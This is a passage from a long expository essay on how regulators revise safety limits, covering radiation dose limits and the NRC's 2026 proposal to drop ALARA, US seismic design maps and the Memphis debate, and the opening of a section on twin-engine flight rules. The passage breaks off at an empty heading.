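| 1990 | Average of 2 rem a year over five years, and at most 5 rem in any one year | 20 |

The 1977 revision left the limit at 50 mSv but changed the reasoning behind it. The ICRP introduced effective dose and separated cancer from tissue effects. It compared a radiation worker's estimated risk of fatal cancer with the risk of death in other occupations that people regarded as safe. The NRC adopted most of this system in 1991. The agency's proposed rule of July 2026, *Reforming and Modernizing the NRC's Radiation Protection Framework*, describes the earlier American limits as implicit judgements about health.

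### Why the ICRP cut the limit in 1990

Two developments raised the estimated risk to atomic bomb survivors. The first was longer follow-up. Researchers had tracked the survivors since 1950, and by the mid-1980s many of those exposed as children were reaching the ages at which cancer becomes common. Their extra risk was growing roughly in proportion to the ordinary risk at each age, so a projection that assumed a fixed number of extra deaths each year had understated the lifetime total.

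The second was a correction to the doses. The Hiroshima survivors had not worn dosimeters, so physicists had reconstructed each person's exposure from the bomb's output, the distance and the shielding. A new reconstruction in 1986 showed far fewer neutrons at Hiroshima than the previous one had. The number of cancers stayed the same but the estimated doses were lower, so the estimated risk per unit of dose went up. For example, if 100 extra cancers followed a combined dose of 1,000 Sv, the risk is one in ten per sievert, but if the combined dose was really 500 Sv, the risk is one in five.

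In 1977 the ICRP put the risk of fatal cancer at about 1% per sievert. In 1990 it put the figure for adult workers at 4%. It reached that figure after halving the risk estimated from atomic bomb survivors, because it judged that a slow dose does less harm than the sudden one they received.

A worker who receives the full limit every year for 40 years accumulates 2,000 mSv under the old limit of 50 mSv a year and 800 mSv under the new limit of 20 mSv a year.

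| Added lifetime risk of fatal cancer | 40 years at 50 mSv | 40 years at 20 mSv |
|---|---|---|
| With the 1977 coefficient (1% per Sv) | 2% | 0.8% |
| With the 1990 coefficient for workers (4% per Sv) | 8% | 3.2% |

The ICRP's 2007 report gave a coefficient of 4.1% for workers, based on a slightly different measure that also accounts for non-fatal cancers. Using this coefficient barely changes the results.

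The estimated risk rose fourfold, but the ICRP cut the limit only to two-fifths of its old value. A worker at the new limit therefore faces a higher estimated risk, 3.2%, than the ICRP estimated in 1977 for a worker at the old limit. The ICRP had judged that the highest tolerable lifetime dose was about 1 Sv, received fairly evenly over a career of nearly 50 years, which gives 20 mSv a year. The 4% estimate came from better evidence, but the ICRP chose 1 Sv by judging how much risk a worker should have to accept.

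### Why the United States kept 50

The NRC was finishing its own revision when the ICRP's recommendation came out. In 1991 it kept the limit for workers at 50 mSv a year, citing what it called its regulatory experience. But it did adopt the lower limit for the public, 1 mSv a year, that the ICRP had recommended in 1985.

The NRC reconsidered the worker limit after the ICRP reissued its advice in 2007. Its staff recommended preparing the case for a lower limit, but in 2012 the commissioners refused, while allowing work on other parts of the revision to continue. A call for comments in 2014 drew 90 individual responses and about 3,000 form letters, mostly from people who doubted that the safety benefits would justify the costs. In December 2016 the NRC dropped the project, concluding that the existing rules still gave adequate protection.

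Few American workers come near 50 mSv, so the difference between the two limits has mattered less than it might appear from the table. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission credits this mostly to a second rule, ALARA, which requires companies to keep doses "as low as reasonably achievable" beneath the limit. A company can comply with the limit and still break this rule if it ignores a cheap and obvious way to reduce exposure. Because ALARA was in force, the United States could reject the ICRP's limit with little harm to most workers.

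The two authorities also disagree about the dose limit for the lens of the eye. Regulators had treated cataracts as a tissue effect with a high threshold, and limited the lens to 150 mSv a year. In 2011 the ICRP concluded from newer studies that cataracts could follow a total dose of about 500 mSv, even if it built up over years. It cut its recommended limit to an average of 20 mSv a year over five years, with no more than 50 mSv in any single year. An American advisory council recommended a limit of 50 mSv a year in 2016.

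The NRC has kept its annual limit for the lens of the eye at 150 mSv. It calls the findings preliminary and notes that a year at the limit delivers less than half the new threshold of 500 mSv. That comparison is a weak defence if the damage accumulates, because a worker receiving 150 mSv a year would pass the threshold during the fourth year. The NRC does take the evidence seriously elsewhere in the same document, where it proposes to stop listing cataracts as an example of an effect with a threshold and to exclude the lens from a new arrangement that lets workers exceed their annual limits.

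### The INWORKS study of nuclear workers

Nuclear workers receive their radiation dose over decades, unlike atomic bomb survivors, who received theirs in an instant. In *Cancer mortality after low dose exposure to ionising radiation in workers*, Richardson, Leuraud and colleagues (2023) tested whether the workers' death rate rose with their accumulated dose. Their project, the International Nuclear Workers Study (INWORKS), combined records from France, Britain and the United States. It covered 309,932 people who had worn personal dosimeters, according to *Low dose exposure to ionising radiation and cancer risk* (2023), a summary by the Australian radiation agency, ARPANSA. The researchers analysed deaths between 1944 and 2016, including more than 28,000 from solid cancers.

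The workers' death rate from solid cancer rose by 52% per gray, with a 90% confidence interval of 27% to 77%. Hardly any worker accumulates a whole gray. At 100 milligrays (mGy), a tenth of a gray, the estimate implies a rate about 5% higher than that of an otherwise similar unexposed worker. If 20% would ordinarily die of solid cancer, that is about one extra death among 100 such workers, or roughly 10% per sievert. This crude conversion ignores age and other causes of death, but it gives about twice the coefficient that regulators use.

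Halving the coefficient for slow doses could account for the gap. BMJ Group's *Findings should inform rules on workplace protection from low-dose radiation, say researchers* (2023) reports that the researchers found no evidence of a smaller risk per unit of dose at low dose rates. They hope the ICRP will consider the results when it next revises its system. If the ICRP stopped halving the coefficient, 40 years at 20 mSv would carry an estimated risk of 6.4%.

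Scimex's *Nuclear workers' health may be at risk from low-dose radiation* reports that the risk per gray almost doubled when the researchers looked only at workers with the lowest accumulated doses. This estimate is less precise because the difference in deaths between exposed and unexposed workers is smaller in that range.

Smoking and asbestos are possible alternative explanations, since workers with higher doses may also have smoked more or handled more insulation containing asbestos. The researchers had no smoking histories for most of the cohort, but when they excluded deaths from lung cancer and pleural cancer (cancer of the lining around the lungs), the estimate changed only modestly. Early dosimeters were also less accurate than modern ones, and a dosimeter badge cannot record radioactive material that a worker has inhaled.

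A British study that followed 167,003 radiation workers for an average of 32 years found a lower figure (Haylock, Gillies and colleagues, 2018, *Cancer mortality and incidence following external occupational radiation exposure*). Deaths from all cancers except leukaemia rose by 28% per sievert, with a 90% interval of 6% to 53%. This interval overlaps the one from INWORKS, so the two studies do not clearly conflict. They are also not independent, because INWORKS includes many of the same British workers.

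In July 2025, by contrast, researchers at Idaho National Laboratory, a government nuclear research centre, judged that many studies in the wider literature had serious flaws and contradicted one another. They also found that studies had generally not shown statistically significant harm below 100 mSv at low dose rates. They recommended annual limits of 50 mSv for workers and 5 mSv for the public, the latter five times the present limit.

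However, a non-significant result is weak evidence of safety when a study is too small to detect the expected effect. INWORKS is large enough to be informative, and it found a steeper slope at low doses, where a threshold would predict a flat line. The NRC itself cites a 2020 analysis suggesting that any threshold for cancer would be no higher than 10 mSv. The exact shape of the dose-response curve remains uncertain. *Updated Mortality Analysis of SELTINE, the French Cohort of Nuclear Workers, 1968–2014* describes the effects as well established above 100 mGy, with questions still open below that level.

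### Executive Order 14300 and the proposed rule

Three petitions in February 2015 asked the NRC to abandon the linear model. The petitioners believed small doses were beneficial, so they wanted a limit of 100 mSv a year for both workers and the public, and no ALARA requirement. The NRC rejected the petitions in August 2021. The Hindu's *NRC backs Linear No-Threshold model for radiation safety* lists the US National Academy of Sciences, the ICRP and several federal health agencies among the bodies that supported the model.

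On 23 May 2025 President Donald Trump issued Executive Order 14300, which directed the NRC to reconsider both the linear model and ALARA. It also told the NRC to consider "determinate radiation limits", which would treat any dose below a fixed number as acceptable without further precautions. The American Institute of Physics reported that the order criticised the linear model as lacking a "sound scientific basis". The order also set a goal of quadrupling American nuclear capacity by 2050.

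The NRC's scientific conclusions were much the same as in 2021. It found no consensus on a dose threshold for cancer and no alternative model ready for use in regulation, so its proposed rule keeps the linear model. The proposal also keeps the annual limits of 50 mSv for workers and 1 mSv for the public, but it loosens the rules around those limits.

Companies would follow a "graded approach" instead of ALARA, with set doses triggering set precautions. This would keep the existing requirements that workers who expect more than 1 mSv a year have radiation training and that employers monitor the doses of those who expect more than 5 mSv. The NRC would also accept a cost test for extra precautions, at $5,200 (in 2014 dollars) for each rem of combined dose avoided. A $30,000 shield that spares a crew 10 rem between them costs $3,000 per rem and passes. At $100,000 it fails, and the company could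 leave it out as long as everyone stayed within the limits.

Workers could exceed 50 mSv in a single year by using allowance left over from the previous four. Someone who had received 10 mSv in each of those years would have 210 mSv left of the five-year total of 250 mSv, but a ceiling of twice the annual limit would restrict this year's dose to 100 mSv, which is as much as the ICRP allows in five years. Existing rules already permit 100 mSv in exceptional circumstances, with a lifetime cap and more paperwork, but no company has used this exception since 1991.

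For the public, the NRC would raise the standard for radioactive releases from 0.1 to 0.25 mSv a year. The NRC calculates that, over 70 years, this would raise the added risk of fatal cancer from about 3.5 to 8.7 in 10,000. According to ASNT, a society for industrial testing, an NRC official told a public meeting that the new figure was a threshold for reporting and that companies would still have to monitor releases down to zero. Facilities could also apply case by case for a public limit above 1 mSv, and the present ceiling of 5 mSv on such exceptions would be removed.

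### The case for and against dropping ALARA

NRC chairman Ho Nieh compares ALARA to a road with a speed limit of 55 miles an hour and a second rule that tells drivers to go as slowly as they reasonably can. Texas Public Radio's *Nuclear regulator prepares to abandon a decades-old radiation safety rule* (2026) reports his view that the uncertainty this creates especially hampers designers of new, smaller reactors. Emily Caffrey, a radiation health physicist at the University of Alabama at Birmingham, told the station that ALARA was a fair idea but had in practice forced companies to adopt ever stricter measures.

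The NRC has some evidence for this. Companies differ widely in what they will spend to avoid a given dose, and most spend well above the $5,200 the agency considers worthwhile. But the financial gain looks small relative to the complaint. In its draft analysis, the agency estimates that the whole rule would save the industry about $9.5 million a year, excluding benefits that nobody could quantify, such as faster reactor design.

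Edwin Lyman of the Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, replied that companies would lose their incentive to keep up the practices that have protected workers and the public. The group's *NRC Proposes to Weaken Radiation Protections, Putting Workers and Communities at Risk* objects to dropping ALARA while keeping the linear model. If every dose carries some risk, a dose just under the limit is worse than one well under it, and the regulator still needs a way to require the lower dose when achieving it costs little.

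The cost test could do that job. It prices each unit of dose using a linear cancer coefficient, so it resembles ALARA with a stated stopping point. But the NRC plans to put the test in guidance issued after the rule, as one acceptable method among others. The rule itself contains no figure for companies to meet, and critics had to comment before they could see the guidance.

The NRC expects existing plants to change little because their current programmes would already comply. McDermott (2026), in *As Trump boosts nuclear power, regulators seek to eliminate a longstanding radiation*, reported that the Energy Department had already stopped using ALARA at its own sites. Comments on the NRC's proposal closed on 31 August 2026, after the agency refused requests for an extension. The agency published a final rule on licensing hearings under the same order on 3 November, according to National Law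 Review's *Navigating Nuclear*, but had not yet adopted the radiation rule. Texas Public Radio reported that the radiation rule could take effect early in 2027.

### What US courts require of a revised limit

An American agency that changes a limit may have to defend the change in court, and three Supreme Court decisions set out much of what it must show. The first concerned benzene, an industrial chemical that causes leukaemia. In 1978 the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) cut the workplace limit from 10 parts per million to 1. OSHA reasoned that nobody knew of a safe level for a cancer-causing substance, so the limit should be as low as was feasible for industry.

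The Court struck down the new limit in 1980. Justice John Paul Stevens, writing for four of the five justices in the majority, said OSHA first had to find that workers faced a significant risk at the existing limit and that the lower one would reduce it. He wrote that a one-in-a-billion risk of death from drinking chlorinated water would plainly not be significant, but that a reasonable person might well consider a one-in-a-thousand risk significant. OSHA did not need certainty, and it could rely on cautious assumptions if reputable scientific opinion supported them. The agency estimated the risk and adopted the same limit of 1 part per million in 1987, nine years after its first attempt.

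The benzene decision interprets OSHA's statute, and the NRC works under a different one, but Stevens's example still gives a sense of scale. By the linear model, 40 years at 50 mSv a year carries a risk of 80 in a thousand. A lifetime of releases at the proposed 0.25 mSv a year carries a risk of just under one in a thousand, and a lifetime at the full public limit about 3.5 in a thousand. An agency that uses the model can estimate the risk at any limit it proposes, which OSHA declined to do in 1978.

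The other two decisions apply to federal agencies generally, and to loosening rules as well as tightening them. In 1981 the highway safety agency cancelled a requirement for airbags or automatic seat belts in new cars, because carmakers planned to install belts that drivers could easily detach. In *Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm* (1983), the Court held that an agency must justify cancelling a rule the same way it justifies making one, by examining the evidence and explaining how it leads to the decision. All nine justices agreed that the agency had failed to do this, because it had never considered simply requiring airbags.

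*FCC v. Fox Television Stations* (2009) concerned a stricter policy on swearing in broadcasts. The Supreme Court held that an agency changing its policy must acknowledge the change and give good reasons for the new policy, but need not prove that it is better than the old one. The agency owes a fuller explanation if it contradicts its earlier findings of fact or if people have relied heavily on the old policy. A new administration that wants to undo a numerical limit set by its predecessor, as one tried to do with arsenic in drinking water in 2001, therefore has to give reasons beyond having won an election.

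In Mondaq's *NRC Proposes Overhaul Of Radiation Protection Framework*, the law firm Holland & Knight considers the NRC's proposed rule "more legally durable" because it keeps the linear model, and little new science has appeared since the agency defended that model in 2021. If the NRC had announced a safe threshold, it would have had to explain why it now rejected its own recent reading of the evidence.

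The NRC's reversal on ALARA is harder to defend. In 2021 the NRC told the petitioners that ALARA required only reasonable measures, not the lowest possible dose. It still says so, but now adds that companies and inspectors have overlooked the word "reasonably". An obvious alternative is to keep ALARA and publish the cost test as its definition of reasonable. The NRC considered clarifying ALARA and concluded that this would not be a lasting solution, but the proposal gives little evidence for that conclusion, and a court applying *State Farm* would probably ask for more.

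## Earthquake loads in building codes

American building codes fix a probability, and when seismologists revise their estimates, they recalculate the earthquake load that matches that probability. CDC similarly recalculates the blood lead value from a fixed percentile. A radiation limit, by contrast, is a dose, and regulators use estimates of risk to judge whether it is low enough.

Code writers have twice changed the probability they use to set earthquake loads. In the 1970s they chose a level of shaking that had a 10% chance of being exceeded at a site in 50 years. In 1997 they cut that chance to 2%, and in 2009 they switched to a 1% chance that a building would collapse in 50 years.

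### From hazard map to design force

The US Geological Survey (USGS) estimates how often each fault or region produces earthquakes of each size, and how hard each earthquake would shake a given site. From these estimates it draws a hazard curve, which shows the yearly chance that shaking at the site will exceed any given strength. According to USGS's *Seismic Design Maps & Tools*, the people who develop building codes decide how to apply this hazard information, and the survey then calculates design values by their rules. The survey therefore doesn't choose the point on the curve that builders must use.

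Earthquake load rules start with the Building Seismic Safety Council, a group of engineers and other specialists that writes recommended provisions under contract to the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA). The American Society of Civil Engineers (ASCE) uses these provisions as the main resource for ASCE 7, its standard on design loads, and the International Building Code refers to that standard. The code binds builders only when a state or local government adopts it, and many amend it first.

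The mapped value is a spectral acceleration, the greatest acceleration that a simple structure with a given period would undergo. The period is the time the structure takes to sway back and forth once, about 0.2 seconds for a two-storey building and several seconds for a tall one. Engineers express spectral acceleration as a fraction of the acceleration due to gravity (g).

To get a design force, an engineer adjusts the mapped value for the local soil and multiplies it by two-thirds. The engineer then divides the result by a factor for how far the structure can bend without collapsing, and multiplies by the building's weight. If the value after the soil adjustment is 1.5 g, two-thirds of that is 1 g. The factor for the most flexible type of steel frame is 8, so a low building of this type must resist a sideways force equal to one-eighth of its weight.

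The design value also helps place the building in one of six design categories, from A to F. Higher categories require more elaborate construction and rule out some types of structure. A small change in the map can therefore greatly change the requirements for a building near the boundary between two categories.

### From 475 years to 2,475

The 1971 San Fernando earthquake in California damaged many modern buildings that complied with the code. Engineers responded with a new design framework based on shaking with a 10% chance of being exceeded in 50 years. The Building Seismic Safety Council's *BSSC Project 17 Final Report* (2019) attributes this choice largely to estimates at the time of how often large earthquakes struck the western United States.

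Engineers often restate such a probability as a return period. Let *a* be the chance of exceeding the design shaking in any one year. If each year is independent of the others, the chance of passing 50 years without exceeding it is (1 − *a*)^50. For the 10% rule, this must equal 0.90:

*a* = 1 − 0.90^(1/50) = 0.002105, and 1/*a* ≈ 475 years

For the 2% rule, it must equal 0.98:

*a* = 1 − 0.98^(1/50) = 0.000404, and 1/*a* ≈ 2,475 years

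USGS's *2014 United States (Lower 48) Seismic Hazard Long-term Model Completed* gives the same annual probabilities. A return period is an average, and the actual intervals vary. Shaking at a site has about a 63% chance of exceeding the 475-year level at least once in 475 years, and a 10% chance in the next 50.

The case for the longer return period was based on places where large earthquakes are rare but devastating. In 1988 a magnitude 6.8 earthquake in Armenia caused hundreds of buildings to collapse and killed an estimated 25,000 to 50,000 people. The council's experts wanted to protect American cities from a similar disaster, such as a repeat of the 1811–1812 earthquakes around New Madrid, Missouri, or the 1886 earthquake at Charleston, South Carolina. Seismologists then estimated that a map would need a return period of more than 2,000 years to include the shaking from another New Madrid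 sequence.

The same return period gave very large values in California. The council uses an approximate formula to show why:

percentile of the shaking = 1 − (return period of the earthquake ÷ return period of the shaking)

If a fault produces a large earthquake every 250 years, shaking with a return period of 2,500 years is at the 90th percentile for that earthquake, meaning that only one in ten would shake the site harder. Western engineers considered it uneconomic to design for shaking that strong.

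The 1997 compromise used shaking with a 2% chance of being exceeded in 50 years nationwide, but capped the values near major active faults. The cap was a cautious estimate, at roughly the 84th percentile, of the shaking from the fault's typical large earthquake. The council also introduced the two-thirds multiplier, because engineers believed buildings designed to the existing code could survive shaking about 1.5 times as strong as the design level. This kept design forces in much of coastal California close to their previous values, even though the nominal return period increased fivefold. Most of the tightening was in the centre and east of the country.

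### A target for collapse

Some southeastern cities refused to adopt the 2% maps because they did not want to design for shaking like California's when they believed their risk was much lower. Engineers and seismologists had meanwhile found a technical reason to revise the maps. Luco, Ellingwood and colleagues calculated in *Risk-Targeted versus Current Seismic Design Maps for the Conterminous United States* (2007) that buildings designed for equally rare shaking did not have an equal chance of collapse.

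The difference arises because nobody knows exactly how much shaking a building can withstand. Suppose one building in ten is weak enough to collapse at half the mapped shaking. These weak buildings add one percentage point to the average risk of collapse in a Californian town with a 10% chance of shaking that strong in 50 years, but only 0.4 points in a Tennessee town with a 4% chance. The two towns can still have identical values on the 2% map, because that map uses only one point on each hazard curve.

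Luco and colleagues used the whole curve. For each possible strength, they multiplied the yearly chance of stronger shaking by the probability that the building had that strength, and then added up the results:

P(collapse) = ∫ P(shaking > *c*) · *f*(*c*) d*c*

Here *c* is the shaking at which the building collapses and *f*(*c*) is the probability density of *c*. They then adjusted the mapped value until the chance of collapse over 50 years was 1%. The results for two sites, for a building that sways once every 0.2 seconds, were:

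| | San Francisco Bay Area | Memphis area |
|---|---|---|
| Mapped value under the 2% rule | 1.38 g | 1.29 g |
| Chance of collapse in 50 years | 1.1% | 0.7% |
| Mapped value for a 1% chance of collapse | 1.44 g | 1.04 g |
| Change in mapped value | +4% | −19% |

The council adopted the 1% target in 2009, and ASCE followed in its 2010 standard, ASCE 7-10. *Development of liquefaction-targeted design basis in U.S. seismic provisions* (2026) still describes a risk-targeted definition as current.

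The new definition holds the calculated probability of collapse constant and lets the rarity of the shaking vary from place to place. An inspector can't measure that probability, so the calculation depends on assumptions about building strength. Luco and colleagues assumed that a building designed to the code has a 10% chance of collapse at the mapped shaking. They represented uncertainty in building strength with a lognormal distribution with a logarithmic standard deviation of 0.8. On these assumptions, the median building can withstand about 2.8 times the mapped shaking.

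The maps changed little when Luco and colleagues varied the standard deviation between 0.6 and 1.0, but were more sensitive to the 10% figure. The method also uses the same generic curve for every kind of building. *Modifications to risk-targeted seismic design maps for subduction and near-fault hazards* (2015) warned that the method may give too little protection where the geological setting differs greatly from the one the curve is based on.

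Luco and colleagues chose the 1% target because it was roughly the average risk in the western United States under the existing maps, outside the capped areas. They did not make an independent judgement about how much risk people should accept. The target is uniform across the country except near the faults that produce large earthquakes most often, where the caps were kept. Near the San Andreas fault, the survey calculated a risk of collapse as high as 9.45% in 50 years under its 2014 maps.

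Cook, Liel and colleagues (2019), in *Implications of seismic design values for economic losses*, found that even when buildings had the same collapse risk, their expected losses varied with building type and site. At the sites they studied where design values were capped, those values were up to 30% lower than the collapse target would require, and expected losses were up to 40% higher.

### Whether Memphis should build like California

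People in Memphis, which lies near the New Madrid faults, have argued for more than twenty years about how strong the city's buildings should be. Seth Stein, a seismologist, and Joseph Tomasello, an engineer, led the opposition to the national code. Scientific American's *Is Money Wasted Preparing for a Major Midwest Quake?* quotes Stein as calling Californian construction in the Midwest "a colossal waste of money". He also told Mother Jones (2011) that FEMA's guidelines amounted to an unfunded mandate, because local governments and businesses had to pay for upgrades or risk losing federal money for rebuilding.

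Stein, Tomasello and a colleague estimated in 2003 that the code would raise construction costs in the Memphis area by about 10%, or more than $200 million a year. FEMA estimated average earthquake losses there at $17 million a year. Its figures implied that buildings in Memphis were five to ten times less likely to be damaged than those in San Francisco or Los Angeles.

Arthur Frankel of the Geological Survey set out the opposing case in a 2010 presentation, *Characterizing Earthquake Hazard of the New Madrid Region*. He cited geological traces of similar sequences of large earthquakes around the years 900 and 1450. He put the 50-year chance of another earthquake of magnitude 7.3 to 8.0 at 7–10%, and the chance of one of at least magnitude 6 at 25–40%. Strong shaking also travels farther through the older, colder rock of the central United States than through California's.

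The opponents estimated a much lower chance of a large earthquake. If such earthquakes recur every 500 years, give or take 100, then two centuries after 1812 the next one is not yet due, and the chance of one within 50 years is 0.4% or less. Frankel's calculation allowed the intervals to vary much more widely. The three known sequences give only two intervals, too few to show how regular the earthquakes are. The opponents themselves advised against relying on any exact figure.

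Stein and Frankel also disagreed about satellite measurements of ground movement around New Madrid. Stein and a colleague found that the ground moved by less than 0.2 millimetres a year, and saw no sign of strain building towards another large earthquake. Frankel analysed the data differently and found four times as much strain, enough in his view for an earthquake of at least magnitude 7 every 500 years. Experts at a 2006 workshop generally agreed that 4,000 years of geological and historical evidence outweighed 10 to 15 years of satellite readings that could be interpreted in several ways.

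Tomasello pointed out in *Building Code Seismic Safety Provisions* (2010) that the county around Memphis had never had a building collapse in an earthquake. This is weak evidence of safety if large earthquakes occur about 500 years apart, because most of the city did not exist when the last one struck.

How the New Madrid region compares with California depends on the places and probabilities chosen. Frankel calculated that the design values in the 2010 standard correspond to a peak ground acceleration of 33% of gravity in Memphis and 44% in San Francisco. The figure is 89% at the centre of the New Madrid zone and 78% on the San Andreas fault near San Francisco. *Comment on “How Can Seismic Hazard around the New Madrid Seismic Zone…”* (Wang, Shi and Kiefer, 2005) quotes Frankel as saying that the hazard is similar only at low probabilities. Very rare shaking can therefore be about as strong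 in both regions, even though moderate shaking is far more common in California.

The collapse target accounts for that difference, which is why it lowered the mapped value for the Memphis area by 19%, but it doesn't account for the cost of protection. Aiming for equal safety everywhere may require Memphis to spend more for each life saved than San Francisco does. The opponents' argument about cost depends heavily on their figure of 10% for added construction costs. If the code added only 1%, it would cost $20 million a year, close to FEMA's estimate of average losses. An average also spreads the losses from one catastrophe over centuries, and a city may reasonably pay more than the average loss to avoid that catastrophe.

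The local rules have moved back and forth. In *The balance* (2008), a message to a mailing list about earthquake hazards, Frankel protested that Memphis now allowed buildings designed for less than the median shaking expected in a repeat of the 1811–1812 earthquakes. Shelby County, which includes Memphis, adopted the national guidelines in 2012. FOX13, a local television station, later reported that an ordinance to ease the requirements had passed the second of three readings. Tomasello told the station that the existing rules added 10 to 15% to the cost of a house.

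### The complaint about changing values

Until the late 1990s, building codes divided the country into broad earthquake zones. The zones had little scientific basis, according to Structure magazine, but design forces in a zone stayed the same from one edition of the code to the next unless something extraordinary happened, such as a major earthquake. Contractors in each zone learned one set of methods and kept using them.

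The newer maps changed with the science. Most changes for the council's 2015 provisions were under 20%, but some reversed the direction of earlier revisions. The council's update committee and the main ASCE 7 committee each rejected the new maps before accepting them. FEMA then paid for Project 17, in which engineers and the survey's scientists reconsidered the rules for making the maps. The survey's representatives did much of the technical work but did not vote.

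The Building Seismic Safety Council described how fluctuating values had weakened the code. When Memphis, St. Louis or Charleston moved into a higher design category, builders had to learn new methods that the next edition might make unnecessary. Some local governments expected the requirements to fall again, so they skipped an edition and missed its other safety improvements. The changes gave engineers, officials and owners the impression that the requirements had no firm basis.

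Some of the fluctuation came from the engineers' own adjustments. In the 2009 revision, new equations for predicting ground motion gave surprisingly low values at some western sites. The engineers responded by designing for shaking in its strongest horizontal direction instead of an average of directions, which brought values back to about their earlier level. A later set of equations raised the predictions again in some of the same areas, and because the strongest-direction rule was still in force, design values there rose substantially.

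Project 17 considered averaging each new map with the previous ones. Suppose scientists discover a fault that raises the best estimate at a site from 0.6 g to 0.9 g. With three editions weighted equally, the published value would be 0.7 g in the next edition, 0.8 g in the one after and 0.9 g in the third. ASCE has issued its recent standards every six years, so the full increase would arrive 12 years after the first partial one.

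Most of the committee considered it valid to average new values with those from older editions, since new findings sometimes cancel out earlier ones. Some members objected that averaging would keep models in use after new data had shown them to be wrong. In one example, engineers would spend 12 years designing buildings for less shaking than scientists expected. The committee set averaging aside because it had decided to replace the two mapped values with a database covering many more vibration periods, which made averaging with older editions impractical. It left the idea open for future use.

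To keep the design categories stable, the committee instead recommended mapping them separately, assuming a standard soil type. If a new hazard model shifts a boundary by less than the scientific uncertainty, the code committee can leave the boundary unchanged, while the design forces still follow the new model. This is better than automatic averaging because someone has to examine the reason for each shift, although a committee that dislikes change may dismiss shifts as noise too readily. Assuming a standard soil type also makes the requirements stricter than necessary for some buildings on firm ground and possibly too weak for some on soft ground.

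The committee also considered changing the probability again, to a return period of about 1,250 years. This would have given a roughly uniform 1.5% chance of collapse in 50 years and removed the need for caps in California. But the committee found it unacceptable that shaking from the most important earthquake for Charleston or New York would then have had about a 50% chance of exceeding the mapped value for short buildings.

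A workshop in April 2017 offered little guidance. The organisers split 62 participants into three groups with a similar mix of expertise and asked whether lower values in the mid-South and East would be acceptable, now that scientists believed large earthquakes there were more frequent than previously thought. One group voted 17 to 0 in favour, another 12 to 2 against and the third 18 to 0 against.

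The caps on ground motion needed revision because California's 2014 earthquake model was no longer based on the idea that each fault has a typical large earthquake. One proposal was to state a higher acceptable risk of collapse near active faults and let it fall gradually with distance. The committee refused to specify such a number, preferring that the risk there remain "an essentially uncontrolled outcome of a magnitude selection process", as it had been in the past. It kept the caps but changed how the earthquakes used to set them are chosen, and it kept the 1% target elsewhere. *Risk-targeted alternatives to deterministic ground motion caps in U.S. seismic provisions* (Stewart, Luco and colleagues, 2020) records this proposal and another that the committee rejected, so that a later committee could reconsider them.

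### The 2023 hazard model

The survey's 2023 model covers all 50 states. Some of the largest changes are in Alaska, where the previous model dated from 2007. *The 2023 Alaska National Seismic Hazard Model* reports large increases in predicted shaking, based on more than fifteen years of new data, additional faults and several new source zones.

Elsewhere, much of the change concerns deep sediment, which can amplify the slow shaking that most affects tall buildings. Petersen, Altekruse and colleagues (2024), in *The 2023 U.S. 50-state National Seismic Hazard Model*, modelled basins under Seattle, Portland, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Salt Lake City and California's Central Valley, as well as the Gulf and Atlantic coastal plains. They call the resulting changes from older models substantial. Moschetti, Aagaard and colleagues (2024), in *The 2023 US National Seismic Hazard Model*, also found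 local changes outside the deep basins around San Francisco and Los Angeles.

These findings take years to affect construction. The council has been preparing a 2026 edition of its provisions. According to *2026 NEHRP Recommended Seismic Provisions*, a conference notice from the Earthquake Engineering Research Institute, the new edition is expected to pass into ASCE 7-28 and then the 2030 International Building Code. Local governments would then adopt the code, at least seven years after the model.

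The delay before a new hazard model becomes law leaves time to correct mistakes. On 18 August 2026, USGS released data from a revised version of its 2023 model. The revision restored an earlier weighting of the earthquake-rate models for the central and eastern United States and corrected a few faults there, according to *Mean Seismic Hazard Curves and Uniform-Hazard Ground Motion Values* (USGS, 2026). If each new model had become law at once, builders would have had to follow the change and then its reversal.

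### Buildings that met the old number

A new earthquake map does not change the status of existing buildings the way the 2017 blood pressure guideline gave millions of people a diagnosis as soon as doctors adopted it. The council's provisions are for new construction, and a building that met the code when it was built generally remains legal. Its owner usually has to consider the newer requirements only when making major alterations or changing the building's use. Stricter requirements therefore make a city safer slowly, as new buildings replace old ones. If the requirements become less strict, some existing buildings will be stronger than the current rules require.

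Governments sometimes set stricter requirements for buildings that people need after a disaster. After the 1994 Northridge earthquake, California passed a law requiring hospitals to strengthen or replace vulnerable buildings by set deadlines. *Disastrous Policy Making* (Tomasello, 2010) cited those hospitals' experience as a warning to Memphis about unintended consequences.

FEMA recommended strengthening existing hospitals, schools, and fire and police stations in the Memphis area. Opponents put the cost at 25–33% of the price of a new building, and sometimes much more. They reported that restoring the Memphis veterans' hospital, including earthquake strengthening, cost $64 million, nearly as much as a new building, even though the designers removed nine of the tower's 14 storeys to save money.

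## How far twin-engine airliners may fly from an airport

Since 1985, regulators have let twin-engine airliners fly up to two hours from the nearest suitable airport, then three, then more than five, on condition that their engines rarely fail. An airline can lose this permission after receiving it, whereas a building that met an old earthquake code usually stays legal when the code changes. In April 2018, after engineers found a fault in one type of engine, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) cut the limit for some Boeing 787s from 330 minutes to 140.

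These permissions are called ETOPS, which first stood for extended-range operations with two-engine airplanes and now stands for extended operations. DeSantis's *Engines Turn or Passengers Swim* (2013), a legal history of the programme, takes its title from an industry joke about what the letters stand for.

### The 60-minute rule

From 1936, American airlines flying piston-engined twins had to show that their routes had a landing field at least every 100 miles. By 1945 the government had restricted aircraft with two or three engines to routes within 45 minutes of an airport. The limit for twins later became 60 minutes, measured at the speed the aircraft can hold on one engine in still air.

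According to DeSantis, piston engines in 1952 failed about once every 4,000 flight hours, and a twin would lose both engines on average once in 8 million hours. A simple calculation gives the same figure. The chance that one of the two engines fails in a given hour is 2 in 4,000, and the chance that the other fails within the next hour is 1 in 4,000, so the chance of both is 2 in 16 million, or 1 in 8 million. A fleet of 200 aircraft, each flying 2,500 hours a year, would average one double failure every 16 years. Piston engines also failed more often as they grew more powerful. People called the four-engine Boeing Stratocruiser a trimotor because it lost engines so often.

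Jet engines proved far more reliable than piston engines. The rule limiting twin-engine airliners to 60 minutes from an airport let the FAA's administrator authorise exceptions, and in 1977 the agency began allowing flights in the Caribbean up to 75 minutes from an airport. The basic 60-minute limit has stayed in place. Regulators have loosened it by granting longer exceptions with conditions attached, and they can withdraw these exceptions without rewriting the rule.

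### Objections in the 1980s

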